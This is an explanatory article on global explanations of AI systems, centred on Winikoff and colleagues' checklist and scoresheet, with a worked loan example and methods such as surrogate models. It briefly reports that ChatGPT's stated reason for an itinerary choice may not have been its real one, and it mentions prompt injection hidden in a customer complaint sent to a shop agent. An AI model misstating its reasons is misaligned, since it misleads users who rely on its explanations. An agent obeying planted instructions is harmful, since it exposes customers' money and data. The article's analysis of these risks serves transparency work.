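# Checklists for Global Explanation of AI Systems

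## What is a global explanation, and who needs one?

A global explanation of an AI system describes how the system works, and how well it works, in general. A local explanation accounts for one particular output. People ask for both, often about the same system. Suppose a bank uses AI to assess loan applications. An applicant whom the bank turns down wants to know why, while the loan officer who works with the system's recommendations every day wants to know how the system works and when to rely on it.

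The applicant needs a local explanation. It might list the main factors in the decision, or it might be a counterfactual, which states what would have had to be different for the bank to approve the loan. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) argues that counterfactuals are particularly helpful when they concern something the person can change. Learning how a higher income would affect the result helps a loan applicant more than learning what would happen if she lived in another country.

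The loan officer needs a global explanation. Beaudouin and colleagues compare this to a car's user manual, which covers how the car works and the limits on its use. Global explanations vary widely in depth. In a lawsuit over an accident, investigators may need the source code and the training data. For ordinary purposes, an overview like the one Google gives of its search engine is enough. But an overview that says only that a system uses a neural network to approximate a complicated function is inadequate, because it gives almost no information.

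Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, distinguish local explanations, which relate to a specific execution (one run of the system), from global explanations, which do not and are more general but less detailed. Some practitioners instead call a general understanding of a system "interpretability" and use "explainability" only for individual decisions, so a product advertised as explainable may offer only local explanations.

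Global and local explanations cannot replace each other. One of the systems that Winikoff and colleagues examined generates medical images, converting a scan made with one radioactive tracer into an imitation of a scan made with another. Its developers documented how it works and how well, but for any single image it can supply only a confidence score. Having a local explanation without a global one can also do harm. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, describe a loan applicant who learns from a local explanation that paying off her debts would make her eligible. If her circumstances are far from anything in the training data, paying the debts may well change the model's output, but the loan officer may still refuse her. To judge whether the advice is sound, someone needs a global explanation of where the system works and where it does not.

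### "How?" and "how well?"

Winikoff and colleagues divide the global question into "how?" and "how well?". For the loan system, an answer to "how?" would cover which facts about an applicant the system takes in, what it computes from them, and whether a person or the software makes the final decision. An answer to "how well?" would cover how accurate it is, what harm its errors can do, and when the bank should not use it at all. Their example of such a limit is a loan-assessment application that suits only salaried employees. A loan officer who had a correct explanation of how the system works, but hadn't been told about this limit, could still use it to assess a self-employed builder with an irregular income.

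Knowing what data a system was trained on helps a reader understand what it learned and where it is likely to do badly. For example, a collection of face photographs from one country reflects that country's population.

People who have to defend or inspect a system as a whole mainly need a global explanation. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the US defence research agency DARPA, considers decision makers who rely on data analysis. They have to convince the executives who sign off on a system and justify its results to shareholders and regulators. They can do this only if they understand how the AI works, what mistakes it can make and what safety measures surround it. For Shen and colleagues, the purpose of a global explanation is to let an expert in the field inspect the model and notice, for example, that it relies on a factor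 that accompanies good repayment without causing it.

### Model cards, FactSheets and system cards

The main formats for describing AI models and systems date from 2018. That August, *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a paper from IBM, proposed that suppliers of AI services publish a document modelled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard and reports its own tests. A FactSheet was meant to cover the whole service, because a system can be unsafe even when its components are safe. A speech translation service, for example, may combine separate models for recognising, translating and synthesising speech.

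Two months later, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card is a one- or two-page record of a single trained model. They had seen commercial face-analysis products fail disproportionately on darker-skinned women, and the errors had come to light only after release. Their card has nine sections, including intended use, training data, metrics and ethical considerations. The intended-use section also lists out-of-scope uses, an idea they took from warning labels on food and toys.

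In 2022, Meta moved from documenting models to documenting whole systems, with a prototype "system card" for the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed. *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gave the reason that a model card cannot show what a model does in use, since the same kind of image classifier may help to flag harmful content in one system and to choose recommendations in another. Fortune (2023) reported that by June 2023 Meta was publishing 22 system cards for Facebook and Instagram and expanding a feature called "Why am I seeing this?", which tells a user why a particular item appeared. The system cards are global explanations, and the feature adds local explanations of the same products.

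AI laboratories took up the name "system card" but changed the emphasis, so two documents with that name can have rather little in common. OpenAI credits both model cards and system cards as inspiration in a footnote to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, on an image generator. It describes the scope of its later *Sora 2 System Card*, on a video generator, as capabilities, potential risks and safety measures. Most of that belongs under "how well?", whereas Meta's first card mainly answered "how?".

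### The questions users ask

Developers designed all of these formats, largely based on what they thought readers should know. Winikoff and colleagues also drew on two interview studies when they wrote their Global Explanation Checklist.

The first is *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020), which began by reviewing the available methods for explaining machine-learning models and identifying which user question each could answer. For example, a decision tree fitted to imitate a complex model can answer "how does it work?". The paper then added three kinds of question that call for plain description, covering the data, the output and the performance. The resulting question bank has nine categories, which divide into global and local as follows.

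| Category | What the user wants to know | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What data did the system learn from? | Global |
| Output | What does it produce, and what can I do with that? | Global |
| Performance | How accurate is it, and what mistakes does it make? | Global |
| How | What is its overall logic? | Global |
| Why | Why did this case get this result? | Local |
| Why not | Why did this case not get the other result? | Local |
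| What if | What would the result be if this case were different? | Local |
| How to be that | What would have to change for a different result? | Local |
| How to still be this | What could change without altering the result? | Local |

Liao and colleagues then interviewed 20 user-experience and design practitioners at IBM about the question bank, for 45 to 60 minutes each. Each practitioner picked an AI product and listed the questions its users ask before going through cards that showed the categories. If time allowed, they also ranked the cards. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. Of the other 46, the researchers set aside 22 as specific to one product and grouped the remaining 24 under "Others". These included questions about how the system changes over time, what its terms mean, and other people's experience with it.

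The rankings are much weaker evidence against global explanation than they first appear. "Why?" often came first, and performance repeatedly came last, especially for users with no background in AI and for less critical decisions, which surprised the researchers. But practitioners hesitated to show accuracy figures because lay users find them hard to interpret, and because accuracy on test data may differ from the accuracy people experience. Users did want to know whether the performance was good enough for their purpose and what kind of mistake to expect. One practitioner observed that doctors who fear missing a tumour will tolerate many false alarms. The low rank therefore seems to apply to the bare score, and is weak evidence that users do not care whether the system works.

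What people wanted to know also depended on timing and their role. Users wanted to know about the data mostly when they first encountered a system. People who worked in quality control, or who could adjust the model or its data, were interested in the system's overall logic. One practitioner could not imagine busy doctors pausing to read more about the AI, but thought they would probably want some confirmation of how it makes decisions.

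This evidence is second-hand because the designers were speaking for their users. The designers also all worked for one company, mostly on products for analysis and decision support. The question bank has still proved practical. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, turned it into a design procedure that starts from users' questions and chooses explanation techniques to answer them, and tried it on a tool that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

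### What experienced professionals want to know

In the second study, reported in *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. They included former military personnel, government scientists, private-sector scientists and independent consultants. The seven prepared questions ranged from whether the participant's organisation used any AI to what the participant needed to know about a system to exercise their responsibilities properly. Interviews took 15 to 50 minutes and averaged 23.

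Participants referred more to global explanation than to local, although most of the explanation software the researchers knew of delivered local explanations. One participant wanted only global explanation. This may be weak evidence, because the researchers support the comparison with quotations and give no count. Their questions also favored global explanation, since two of the seven were about how AI systems work and none was about a particular decision. The IBM practitioners, who had cards for both kinds, often put "why?", a question about a particular decision, at the top.

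Participants needed a global explanation to cover how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works. They asked for edge cases, where a system reaches the limits of its data. One participant explained that a system will earn adequate trust if it stays well within familiar situations. But policy makers and lawyers will want to see the edge cases, and so will users, depending on how soon they encounter them. Edge cases also blur the distinction between global and local explanations, because a person learns a general limit from a single example. One developer said he could accept a general explanation after seeing enough specific examples.

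Participants mentioned data more often than algorithms. Eleven or twelve of the 18 participants (the article gives two slightly different lists) said they needed to know about the data, or to see how outputs follow from inputs in more scenarios. They wanted to know what data the system was trained on, what biases that data had, and whether it matched the situation at hand. Participants also asked about matters outside the model, such as how the system connects to other software and other units of the organisation.

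Participants also wanted to talk to somebody. Five complained that explanations were always at the wrong level of detail. One of them had got further by sitting next to the developers and asking "a lot of dumb questions" than by going through the sales staff. If that experience is common, even a complete written description will not be enough on its own. Winikoff and colleagues therefore give access to developers and access to trusted domain experts their own boxes, separate from those for global explanation.

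Four participants, however, did not care or did not need to know how the AI works, and only three said outright that they wanted such explanations. Around half expressed interest in receiving explanations of any kind. Yet eleven held that they or others must sometimes be able to examine the technical details. Participant 12 is counted both among those who saw no need for technical depth and among those who sometimes want it. Hoffman and colleagues attribute such contradictions to differences in skills, goals and cognitive style. Another likely cause is that several of their tallies combine what participants wanted for themselves with what they thought other people needed.

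### Why one explanation per group does not work

Writing a separate explanation for each stakeholder group, such as users, regulators and developers, may not work well because people's roles and needs overlap. Hoffman and colleagues began with groups of this sort and found that all but two of their participants had experience in more than one role. Four described themselves as end users although their main job was something else. Lawyers and contracting staff may also want similar explanations, and end users and policy analysts may both need the edge cases. The researchers still published a "playbook" of needs by role, which they regard as a first pass. Winikoff and colleagues went further and dropped the stakeholder classification in IEEE 7001, a transparency standard with five such groups.

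How much explanation is enough still depends on the reader's purpose. Winikoff and colleagues give the example of an elderly person who relies on a domestic robot, who needs to know less about its workings and limitations than the agency that certifies such robots for home use. Beaudouin and colleagues make a similar point about a semi-autonomous car that fails to slow for a cyclist. The driver needs to know that the car has not recognised the cyclist, so that she can brake. An engineer investigating afterwards needs a record of every subsystem, which would have been useless to the driver at the time. The same person may need a short explanation in one role and a long one in another.

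It is hard to tell how far the 2023 findings extend beyond the people interviewed. Sixteen of the 18 were men, all 18 held postgraduate degrees and were in mid-career or later, and the researchers recruited them through their own professional contacts. Thirteen commented on what other people need to make sense of AI. Neither study set out to interview people subject to a system's decisions, such as the applicant whom the bank turned down. Mitchell and colleagues did count such people among the readers of a model card, which might help them understand a system or pursue a remedy. Few later formats have made them the main audience. In *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues reviewed 39 studies that proposed checklists for documenting AI and found that developers made up 61% of the intended audience and end users 11%.

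## What does the checklist ask, and how is it filled in?

Anyone who fills in the Global Explanation Checklist first has to decide which reader the description is for. The checklist has nine boxes to tick or leave blank. Winikoff and colleagues presented it in May 2025 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, as a supplement to a longer form they call the XAI scoresheet (XAI stands for explainable AI). They wanted to give developers and assessors more guidance than existing standards offer. The European Union's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, for example, has only two questions about explanation. One is whether the developer explained the system's decisions to users, and the other is whether the developer keeps asking users if they understand those decisions. A developer could answer yes to both without describing the system as a whole.

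### The nine boxes

The boxes fall into three groups:

- How the system operates
  - its structure
  - its process
- How well the system functions
  - its performance
  - its risks, including ethical issues
  - its limitations
- If the system uses training data
  - information about the data, such as its source and size
  - information about how the developers prepared the data, such as selection and cleaning

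The first two lines have their own boxes. The third is only a condition, so the two boxes below it don't apply to a system that runs on hand-written rules.

Structure means the static parts of a system and how they connect, and process means what the system does when it runs. Readers need both. For example, a diagram of a loan-assessment system might show a trained model, a database of credit histories and a set of lending rules without showing whether the rules apply before or after the model scores the applicant.

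Performance is how well the system does its task when people use it as intended, in its intended setting. For a system meant to assess salaried loan applicants, this includes its accuracy on those applicants. Limitations are the boundaries of that intended use, so a warning not to use the system for self-employed applicants belongs under limitations. Winikoff and colleagues suggest documenting these boundaries with edge cases, which many of the professionals interviewed by Hoffman's group had asked for. Risks are the harms that could follow from using the system, even within its limits. For example, it will sometimes recommend refusing a salaried applicant who would have repaid.

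The first training-data box covers where the data came from, how the developers obtained it, how much there is and who is in it. The second covers selection, cleaning and quality checks. Winikoff and colleagues also place the training method here, including hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training. Some facts about data also belong under limitations. For example, if a data set adequately covers only certain demographic groups, readers need to know that the system is unsuitable for the others.

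The two data boxes set a lower bar than the other seven, because they require only that information "is available" rather than an "adequate description". On a literal reading, one sentence about the source and size of the data would earn a tick, even if it barely helped the reader.

### The rule for ticking

An assessor should normally tick a main box only after ticking every box indented under it. For "how the system operates", those boxes are structure and process. For "how well the system functions", they are performance, risks and limitations. Winikoff and colleagues state this as an expectation, writing that it would be unusual to call a description of how a system works adequate if it left out the structure or the process. An assessor can therefore make an exception if they can defend it.

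They give no such rule for training data. The two data boxes belong to neither main box, so an assessor could tick both main boxes for a system whose developer had disclosed nothing about its data. That is probably an oversight, since elsewhere they treat information about data as part of the answer to both "how?" and "how well?". A sensible assessor would leave "how well" blank if the reader can't judge where the system is likely to fail because information about the data is missing.

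### The larger scoresheet

The results for the two main boxes go into the XAI scoresheet, where global explanation takes up only two lines. The scoresheet begins with basic information about whether the source code and training data are available, and whether the assessors can talk to the system's developers and to trusted experts in the field. Training data here means the data itself, so if a hospital can fully describe its patients' scans but can't release them, the assessors answer "no" on the scoresheet but still tick the data boxes on the checklist.

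The next question is about veracity, meaning whether the reliability of the system's explanations is low or high, and what the developers have done to make them reliable. An explanation is fairly trustworthy if the software draws it directly from the module that made the decision, or from a log of what that module did. If it comes from a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the real one, the two can diverge, so the developers need to test whether they agree. Winikoff and colleagues also suggest that assessors find two cases that the system treats differently and check whether its explanation mentions only features that the cases share. If a bank's system approves one applicant and refuses another with the same salary, a low salary cannot be the whole reason for the refusal.

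The rest of the form deals with local explanations. It records whether they can vary from person to person, whether users can ask follow-up questions, and whether each explanation comes with a level of confidence and a statement of how far it generalises. It also records the concepts the explanations use, such as goals, beliefs or features of the input, and the kinds of question the system can answer, such as "Why?" and "What if?". The last item is whether the software produces explanations automatically or a person has to put them together.

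The veracity question applies only to local explanations, not global ones. Under the instructions, an assessor answers "not applicable" if a system has no local explanations, even if the developer's general description of the system is out of date or false. No other item on the scoresheet or the checklist covers whether that description is true. An assessor could, and probably should, treat a false description as inadequate, but the written guidance is about whether the information is sufficient for its readers.

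### What counts as adequate

Before ticking any item on Winikoff and colleagues' checklist, the assessor identifies the relevant stakeholders and their goals, then the risks in that field of application and how much risk is acceptable. Only then can the assessor judge whether the information would give those stakeholders an understanding good enough for their goals. The form of the information matters as well as its content, and it can be useful to record whether the developer provides a fixed document or an interactive manual.

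The *Checklist Explainable AI* from HU University of Applied Sciences Utrecht, which came out of work with the financial sector, similarly organises explanation around the reader. One of its eight categories covers the stakeholders and their needs. The category on general policies applies to a whole organisation, but the organisation has to work through the other seven separately for each use of AI.

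### A constructed example

In an invented example, a bank has built a system that assesses loan applications, and its developers have written a four-page document about it. A clerk who uses the system's recommendations every day needs the document to know when to rely on them. She can tolerate an occasional mistake because a colleague reviews her decisions. A certifier needs the document to decide whether the bank may use the system at all. He can tolerate far fewer mistakes, since an error he overlooks could affect thousands of applicants, possibly all from the same group.

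| Box | What the document contains | Clerk | Certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Four parts: application form, link to a credit agency, trained model, lending rules | Tick: she can see where the information about an applicant comes from | Blank: without the type of model or any version numbers, he cannot tell whether the system he inspects is the one in use |
| Process | Each step from form to recommendation, with the cut-off scores; the clerk makes the decision | Tick: she knows where her own judgement comes in | Tick: he can follow an application through and check the cut-offs |
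| **How it operates** | | **Tick** | **Blank**, because structure is blank |
| Performance | In a test on 5,000 past loans, 4% of the applicants whom the system would have approved did not repay | Tick: she knows roughly how often an "approve" is wrong | Blank: there are no figures for separate groups, and none for good applicants whom the system would have refused |
| Risks | The system will refuse some people who would have repaid, so clerks should check every refusal by hand | Tick: she knows which mistake to look for and what to do about it | Blank: there is no estimate of how often this happens or who suffers from it |
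| Limitations | Salaried employees only, and loans of up to $50,000 | Tick: she can tell which applications to assess without the system | Tick: the boundaries are definite enough for him to test |
| **How well it functions** | | **Tick** | **Blank**, because performance and risks are blank |
| Training data | 60,000 loans that the bank granted from 2018 to 2023 | Tick: she can see that the system learned from the bank's own customers | Tick: he has the source and size, and can see that people whom the bank refused are missing |
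| Preparation of the data | The developers removed incomplete records | Tick: she needs no more than this | Blank: he cannot tell how many records they removed, or whose |

The document passes for the clerk but fails for the certifier. An annex listing the components, the test results by group and an account of the discarded records might be enough for the certifier, and the clerk would not need to read it. Assessors could disagree about the last row, because some information about the preparation is available and a lenient assessor could tick the box for both readers.

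When the certifier leaves an item blank, the shortcoming is in the document, and the system itself may still be excellent. A poor system can earn every tick if its developers describe its failings candidly and in enough detail.

The accepted risk can change the result even when the reader stays the same. If the bank used the system only for loans of $200, the certifier might accept an overall error rate without figures for each group. A completed checklist therefore means little unless it states the reader's role and the level of risk the assessor had in mind. Neither form has a line for these, so assessors would have to add them.

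### Six systems

Winikoff and colleagues applied the scoresheet to six systems, ignoring improvements that developers could have made. The first was ChatGPT. They asked it for a three-day itinerary for Wellington, New Zealand, and then asked why it had recommended a wine region and why it had left out a particular café. For a later one-day itinerary, they asked why it had chosen the cable car instead of a tour of parliament. They had expected ChatGPT to do rather badly, but it answered many kinds of question. However, they had no information about any steps to ensure that its explanations reflected its actual reasons, and concluded that users could not rely on them.

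The transcripts also contain a hint that one of ChatGPT's stated reasons was not the real one. ChatGPT said it left out parliament partly for lack of time, but when the researchers asked it to fit a Māori cultural evening into the same one-day visit, it added an optional tour of parliament. The researchers' earlier question may have prompted the change, so this is only weak evidence.

This assessment covered ChatGPT as it stood in early 2025 or before. The transcripts have no dates or model versions, and the result should not be applied to later versions. Researchers have since proposed stricter checks for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *From Features to Actions* (2026) recommends judging an agent's explanations against a complete record of the run, and testing whether they stay consistent when someone replays the run.

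The second system, the medical image generator described earlier, was almost the reverse of ChatGPT. It had a global explanation but gave only a confidence level, such as 0.85, for each individual image. Its developers had obtained their data from a hospital, with privacy and ethics approval.

Two of the systems keep logs that can be used to produce reliable explanations. One is a planner for a service robot that performs tasks such as serving coffee with sugar. It records what it did and why, but its developers have to turn the record into explanations by hand. The other controls simulated drones on a search-and-rescue task. Its programmers built it from explicit goals and plans, and it answers a range of questions automatically.

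The fifth system was harder to fit to the form. It uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several software agents learn by trial and error to cooperate or compete. Its developers provide a summary of the agents' overall policy, which is a global explanation, and a way to ask questions such as "When do the agents do this?". Winikoff and colleagues had to match these questions to the types on their form, and they treated the "when" question as a version of "how to be?" because both concern the conditions that lead to a given behaviour. The answers also look like local explanations, but they describe likely paths, so they do not explain any particular run.

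The sixth system plans taxi journeys using three modules. The top module uses reinforcement learning to select goals, an off-the-shelf planner works out how to reach them, and a deep reinforcement learning module carries out the individual actions. The planner captures enough information for developers to construct highly reliable explanations by hand, but the deep reinforcement learning module offers no explanations. A single answer about the reliability of explanations would therefore mislead the reader about one of these two modules.

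Winikoff and colleagues describe two ways to assess a system whose parts need different answers. They prefer a single scoresheet for the whole system, with notes on which answers apply to which parts. For reliability, for example, the assessor could write "high" for the planner and "not applicable" for the reinforcement learning. If the notes make the form too cluttered, the assessor can fill in a separate scoresheet for each module, and perhaps one for the whole system that refers to the others.

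Another reason to prefer the single form for global explanations is that three separate descriptions could each be adequate without explaining how the modules pass goals and plans to one another. Winikoff (2024) had already argued that work on explainable AI focuses on single components, such as the model that recommends refusing a loan, and that realistic systems need explanations that cover all their components.

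The six cases show that the scoresheet can be filled in for very different kinds of AI and that it reveals real differences between them. They are weaker evidence for the Global Explanation Checklist, because the paper includes no completed checklist for any of the six systems and its discussion mentions global explanations for only two, the image generator and the multi-agent system. Readers therefore cannot see how the authors decided that a description of risks or limitations was adequate.

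### Objections to the form

A tick does not show how good an explanation is. For example, when asked why it had left the wine region out of a one-day visit without a car, ChatGPT gave relevant reasons, such as the distance and the lack of time. When asked why it had left out the café, it listed four attractions of the café but gave no reason for the omission. Both answers would get a tick beside "Why not?". Likewise, a tick for a global explanation could stand for either a vague paragraph on risks or a careful study of them.

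Winikoff and colleagues accept that some useful information will not fit on the form. For example, a "yes" to the question about access to developers does not show how quickly the developers reply or whether they are willing to discuss weaknesses. They say assessors should record such details separately, so that the scoresheet stays a brief summary. They also criticise an earlier scorecard that gives each system a single number from 1 to 7. One number would indeed conceal more than a set of boxes, because it cannot show that a developer has described performance well but ignored limitations.

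Grading each box would show quality while keeping the items separate. *Testing the applicability of a governance checklist*, which concerns AI that assesses students at Italian universities, scores each of 27 items from 0 to 3. An item gets 0 for no evidence, 1 for vague references, 2 for an explicit policy that the university has only partly carried out, and 3 for documented practice with verifiable evidence. On this scale, the certifier in the loan example could give the section on risks a 1 instead of leaving it blank. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) proposes another option, an "explainability card" that pairs a description of an explanation method with measurements of how well it performs. Both formats take the assessor more work, and Winikoff and colleagues deliberately kept their checklist short.

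Even a good explanation may not help the person who receives it. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) tested how human participants responded to explanations of software agents that act on beliefs, desires and intentions. Providing explanations had no clear benefit, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. The explanations were local, so the result does not apply directly to descriptions of whole systems. But it is a reason not to treat a tick showing that information is available as evidence that anyone understands the system better.

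A second objection is that adequacy is a matter of judgement. Two assessors could agree on everything in the bank's document and still disagree about whether a certifier needs error rates for each group. Winikoff and colleagues would reply that the assessor has to settle the stakeholders, their goals and the acceptable risk beforehand. This narrows the disagreement without removing it, since the assessors can argue about a named reader with a known task. The paper does not report how often assessors agree. Judgement seems unavoidable, though. A fixed standard, such as always requiring error rates by group, would be easier to apply but would make the clerk read material she does not need.

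The most serious weakness, which the authors acknowledge, is that only they had used the scoresheet when they published it. The developers of the image generator, the search-and-rescue system and the taxi planner each included at least one of the three authors, so for half of the systems they could answer questions that an outsider would have had to ask the developers. They also developed the scoresheet by repeatedly applying and revising it, so the six systems may have shaped the form they were supposed to test.

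Winikoff and colleagues call for trials with people of different roles, experience levels and backgrounds. They also suggest using the scoresheet before a system exists. A bank that wanted a system for loan decisions could mark the explanations it requires and give the form to the developers, and a regulator might do the same for a whole sector such as transport or policing. For a global explanation, this would mean deciding what a clerk and a certifier each need to know while the developers can still collect the figures.

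There is little sign that anyone has taken up these suggestions. As of May 2026, Winikoff's list of publications contains no later paper whose title refers to using or evaluating the scoresheet, and no published trial by other researchers has been found. Such work may exist under a title that does not mention the scoresheet. In *In Terms of Explainability*, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) still maintain that no universally applicable guide to developing explainable systems exists. Their overview covers the EU's AI Act, the IEEE transparency standard and a checklist for the goodness of explanations, but does not mention the scoresheet.

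## How should a description explain how the system works?

Winikoff and colleagues say a description of how a system works should cover its static structure and its dynamic process, but they do not list what belongs under either, so developers have to work that out for each system.

### Structure

A description of structure should name every part that can change what the system does in use. For the bank's loan system, that might mean:

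- the trained model, with its type and version number
- the data stores that the system reads or writes, such as credit histories
- the lending rules that the bank's staff wrote by hand
- the interfaces, including the application form, the link to the credit agency and the clerk's screen
- any tools, meaning other programs that the system can run
- the people who can overrule the system, change its settings or switch it off

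Version numbers matter because a certifier who approved one version of a model in March knows little about the version that a bank installs in June. The problem grows when the parts come from several suppliers, since one of them can replace a component without telling the bank. In *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, Buckley, Byrne and colleagues propose a unique identifier for every AI system and its operator, similar to the codes that already identify companies in finance. People could then trace a system from its source through the supply chain to the public it affects. They propose this partly because AI agents made up of many AI components are spreading.

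The description also has to show how the parts connect. Suppose the credit agency's data goes to the lending rules but not to the model. An error in an applicant's credit file could then block her application, but it could not lower her score from the model. If the data goes to both, the same error could do either. A diagram shows these connections well if each arrow is labeled with what passes along it.

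### Process

A description of process follows an input through the system until it becomes an output or an action. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, provide an example that fits on one page. They built a music recommender for an experiment on explanations, and it worked as follows:

1. The listener names five artists.
2. The software searches the records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 people with the most similar taste.
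3. It finds the 20 artists those people play most and collects each artist's 25 most popular songs, which makes 500 songs.
4. A set of 100 decision trees predicts whether the listener will like each song. The trees have learned from 1,500 songs that similar people play and 1,500 that dissimilar people play.
5. The software recommends the eight songs with the most confident positive predictions.

Readers can draw conclusions from these steps that they could not draw from a list of parts. For example, they can work out that the system can never recommend an artist's 26th most popular song, however well it would suit the listener.

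For a higher-stakes system, the description should also say who or what decides at each step. "A human reviews every case" is too vague, because it covers both a clerk who reads the application before seeing the recommendation and one who sees only the recommendation and a button to confirm it. What happens if the clerk does nothing also matters, because a refusal that takes effect automatically after two days is in practice the software's decision.

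The description should next cover logging, which Beaudouin and colleagues explain as recording certain program actions in a file just before or after they happen. Auditors depend on logs to find out which factors contributed to a decision. If the bank's software logs only the final result, nobody can later tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a lending rule. A useful description therefore states which steps the software logs, how long the bank keeps the records and who may read them.

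Finally, readers need to know whether the system changes while in use. Some systems stay fixed until the provider releases a new version, while others learn continuously from new cases. If the bank retrains its model every month, a list of the system's steps can stay correct even as its recommendations change. The description should specify what triggers a change, who approves it and whether anyone repeats the tests afterwards.

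### Why an AI agent needs both

A description needs to cover both structure and process, which is particularly clear for AI agents. Suppose an online shop handles complaints with an agent, a language model that can search the order database, send email and make payments. A supervisor watches over the agent.

This list of parts shows that the agent can send money, but not when it may do so. The agent might be free to refund any amount at any hour, or every refund might have to wait for the supervisor.

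A trace, a step-by-step record of one run, shows what a system did but not everything it could do. Suppose a customer tells a shop's AI agent that a lamp arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, reads the returns policy, refunds $40 and sends an apology. The trace shows how the agent handles an ordinary complaint, but not that the same login would let it change prices or read every customer's address. Even a thousand traces would leave this out if the agent had never used that access. The agent could still use that access later, for example if a fraudster hid instructions in a complaint.

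An adequate description combines what each tool can reach with the conditions for using it:

| Tool | What it can reach (structure) | When the agent may use it (process) |
|---|---|---|
| Order database | All orders and addresses since 2020, without the ability to change them | At any time; the software logs each search |
| Payments | Refunds to the customer's original card, up to $500 | Alone up to $50; above that, only after the supervisor approves |
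| Email | Any address | Only to answer the customer who complained |

The description should also state what enforces each limit. If the payment software rejects refunds above $500, the agent cannot exceed that limit. If the $50 limit is only a sentence in the language model's instructions, the model might not follow it. A system card that describes only the model can't contain a table like this, because the shop chooses the tools and permissions.

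### Summarising behaviour from the outside

The most important step is often the hardest to describe, because the model's computation uses a huge number of learned values with no obvious meaning. Developers can still measure how the outputs depend on the inputs.

One technique is permutation importance, which the ICO's *Annexe 3*, a guide from the UK's data protection regulator, lists under the name "global variable importance". The developers first measure the model's error rate on cases with known outcomes. They then shuffle the values of one input, such as income, so that each applicant receives somebody else's income while everything else stays the same. The importance of income is the rise in the error rate:

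importance = error rate after shuffling − error rate before shuffling

If shuffling incomes raises the model's error rate from 8% to 15%, income has an importance of seven percentage points. If shuffling postcodes raises the error rate only to 8.5%, postcode has an importance of half a point.

The results show how much the model relies on an input, but not whether a higher value helps or harms the applicant. They can also understate the importance of an input that overlaps with another. If the form contains both salary and income tax paid, the model can partly make up for shuffled salaries by using the tax figures, so each input may look unimportant even though the two together are decisive. The ICO also warns that several models can fit the same data equally well while relying on different inputs. The results therefore describe only one model, and they don't show what makes people repay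 loans.

A partial dependence plot adds the missing direction by showing how the model's average prediction changes as one input varies. But an average can hide opposite effects. If a longer loan term counts against young applicants and in favour of older ones, the line may be almost flat. To show these differences, developers can draw a separate line for each applicant, which the ICO calls an individual conditional expectation plot.

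#### Surrogate models

Another approach is to fit a surrogate model. The developers run the original model on many inputs, record its outputs and train a simpler model, usually a decision tree or a list of rules, to reproduce them. They then show readers this simpler model. The ICO notes that the surrogate has to be simple enough for people to understand and complex enough to represent the original, a tension that seems unavoidable.

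The usual check is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the original agree:

fidelity = number of inputs with the same output from both models ÷ total number of inputs

Developers should measure how closely the surrogate matches the original model on inputs that they did not use to fit the surrogate. For models that produce a score instead of a decision, the ICO suggests R², which measures how much of the variation in the original's scores the surrogate reproduces.

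High fidelity can be misleading when one outcome is rare. Suppose the bank's model makes 1,000 loan decisions, of which 900 are approvals and 100 are refusals. Here are three possible surrogates:

| Surrogate | Approvals matched (of 900) | Refusals matched (of 100) | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts approval for everyone | 900 | 0 | 90% |
| Misses half the refusals | 900 | 50 | 95% |
| Predicts 50 refusals too many | 850 | 100 | 95% |

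The surrogate in the top row has 90% fidelity but describes nothing about how the model chooses. The next one has 95% fidelity but is wrong about half of the refusals, the decisions people are most likely to challenge. The last one also has 95% fidelity and matches every refusal, but a third of the 150 refusals it predicts are really approvals. A description that relies on a surrogate should therefore report agreement separately for each outcome.

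Even perfect agreement would not prove that the two models base their recommendations on the same factors. If most applicants from one district have low incomes, a tree that uses income may match a model that uses postcodes. A bank that published the tree could then conceal discrimination without knowing it. Winikoff and colleagues suggest running the system on hypothetical cases to see whether changing the supposed reason changes the behaviour. The bank could change only the postcode on each application. If the recommendations change, the model uses postcodes and the tree's explanation is wrong.

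#### Policy summaries

Importance scores and surrogate trees suit systems that make one decision at a time. They are less informative about systems that act in long sequences, such as a team of robots trained by reinforcement learning. The learned rule for choosing an action in each situation is the policy, and a policy summary describes the behaviour that it typically produces. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method of producing such summaries for teams, and theirs was one of the six systems that Winikoff and colleagues assessed. The method has four steps:

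1. Users choose some yes-or-no facts that matter, such as whether a robot has found the victim.
2. The software runs the trained robots many times. It treats situations with the same facts as a single state, and counts how often the robots move from each state to each other state.
3. It finds the most probable path from the start to the completed mission. To do this, it converts each probability *p* into a distance of −log *p*. The most probable path is then the shortest one, which a standard route-finding algorithm can find.
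4. It keeps only the points on the path where a robot completes a task, and shows them in a chart.

In one example, a flying robot and two ground robots carry out a rescue. The counts produce 63 states and 577 transitions, far too many for a person to take in. The most probable path has eight states, and the chart has only three columns. First the flying robot and one ground robot rescue the victim, then the two ground robots remove an obstacle, and finally the flying robot puts out a fire.

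Boggess and colleagues tested the charts on 116 people. With a chart, participants answered an average of 1.8 out of 2 questions correctly, compared with 0.9 when they watched an animation of the same path. This is good evidence that a chart is a better format than an animation. It is weaker evidence for the value of the summary itself, because every participant had one.

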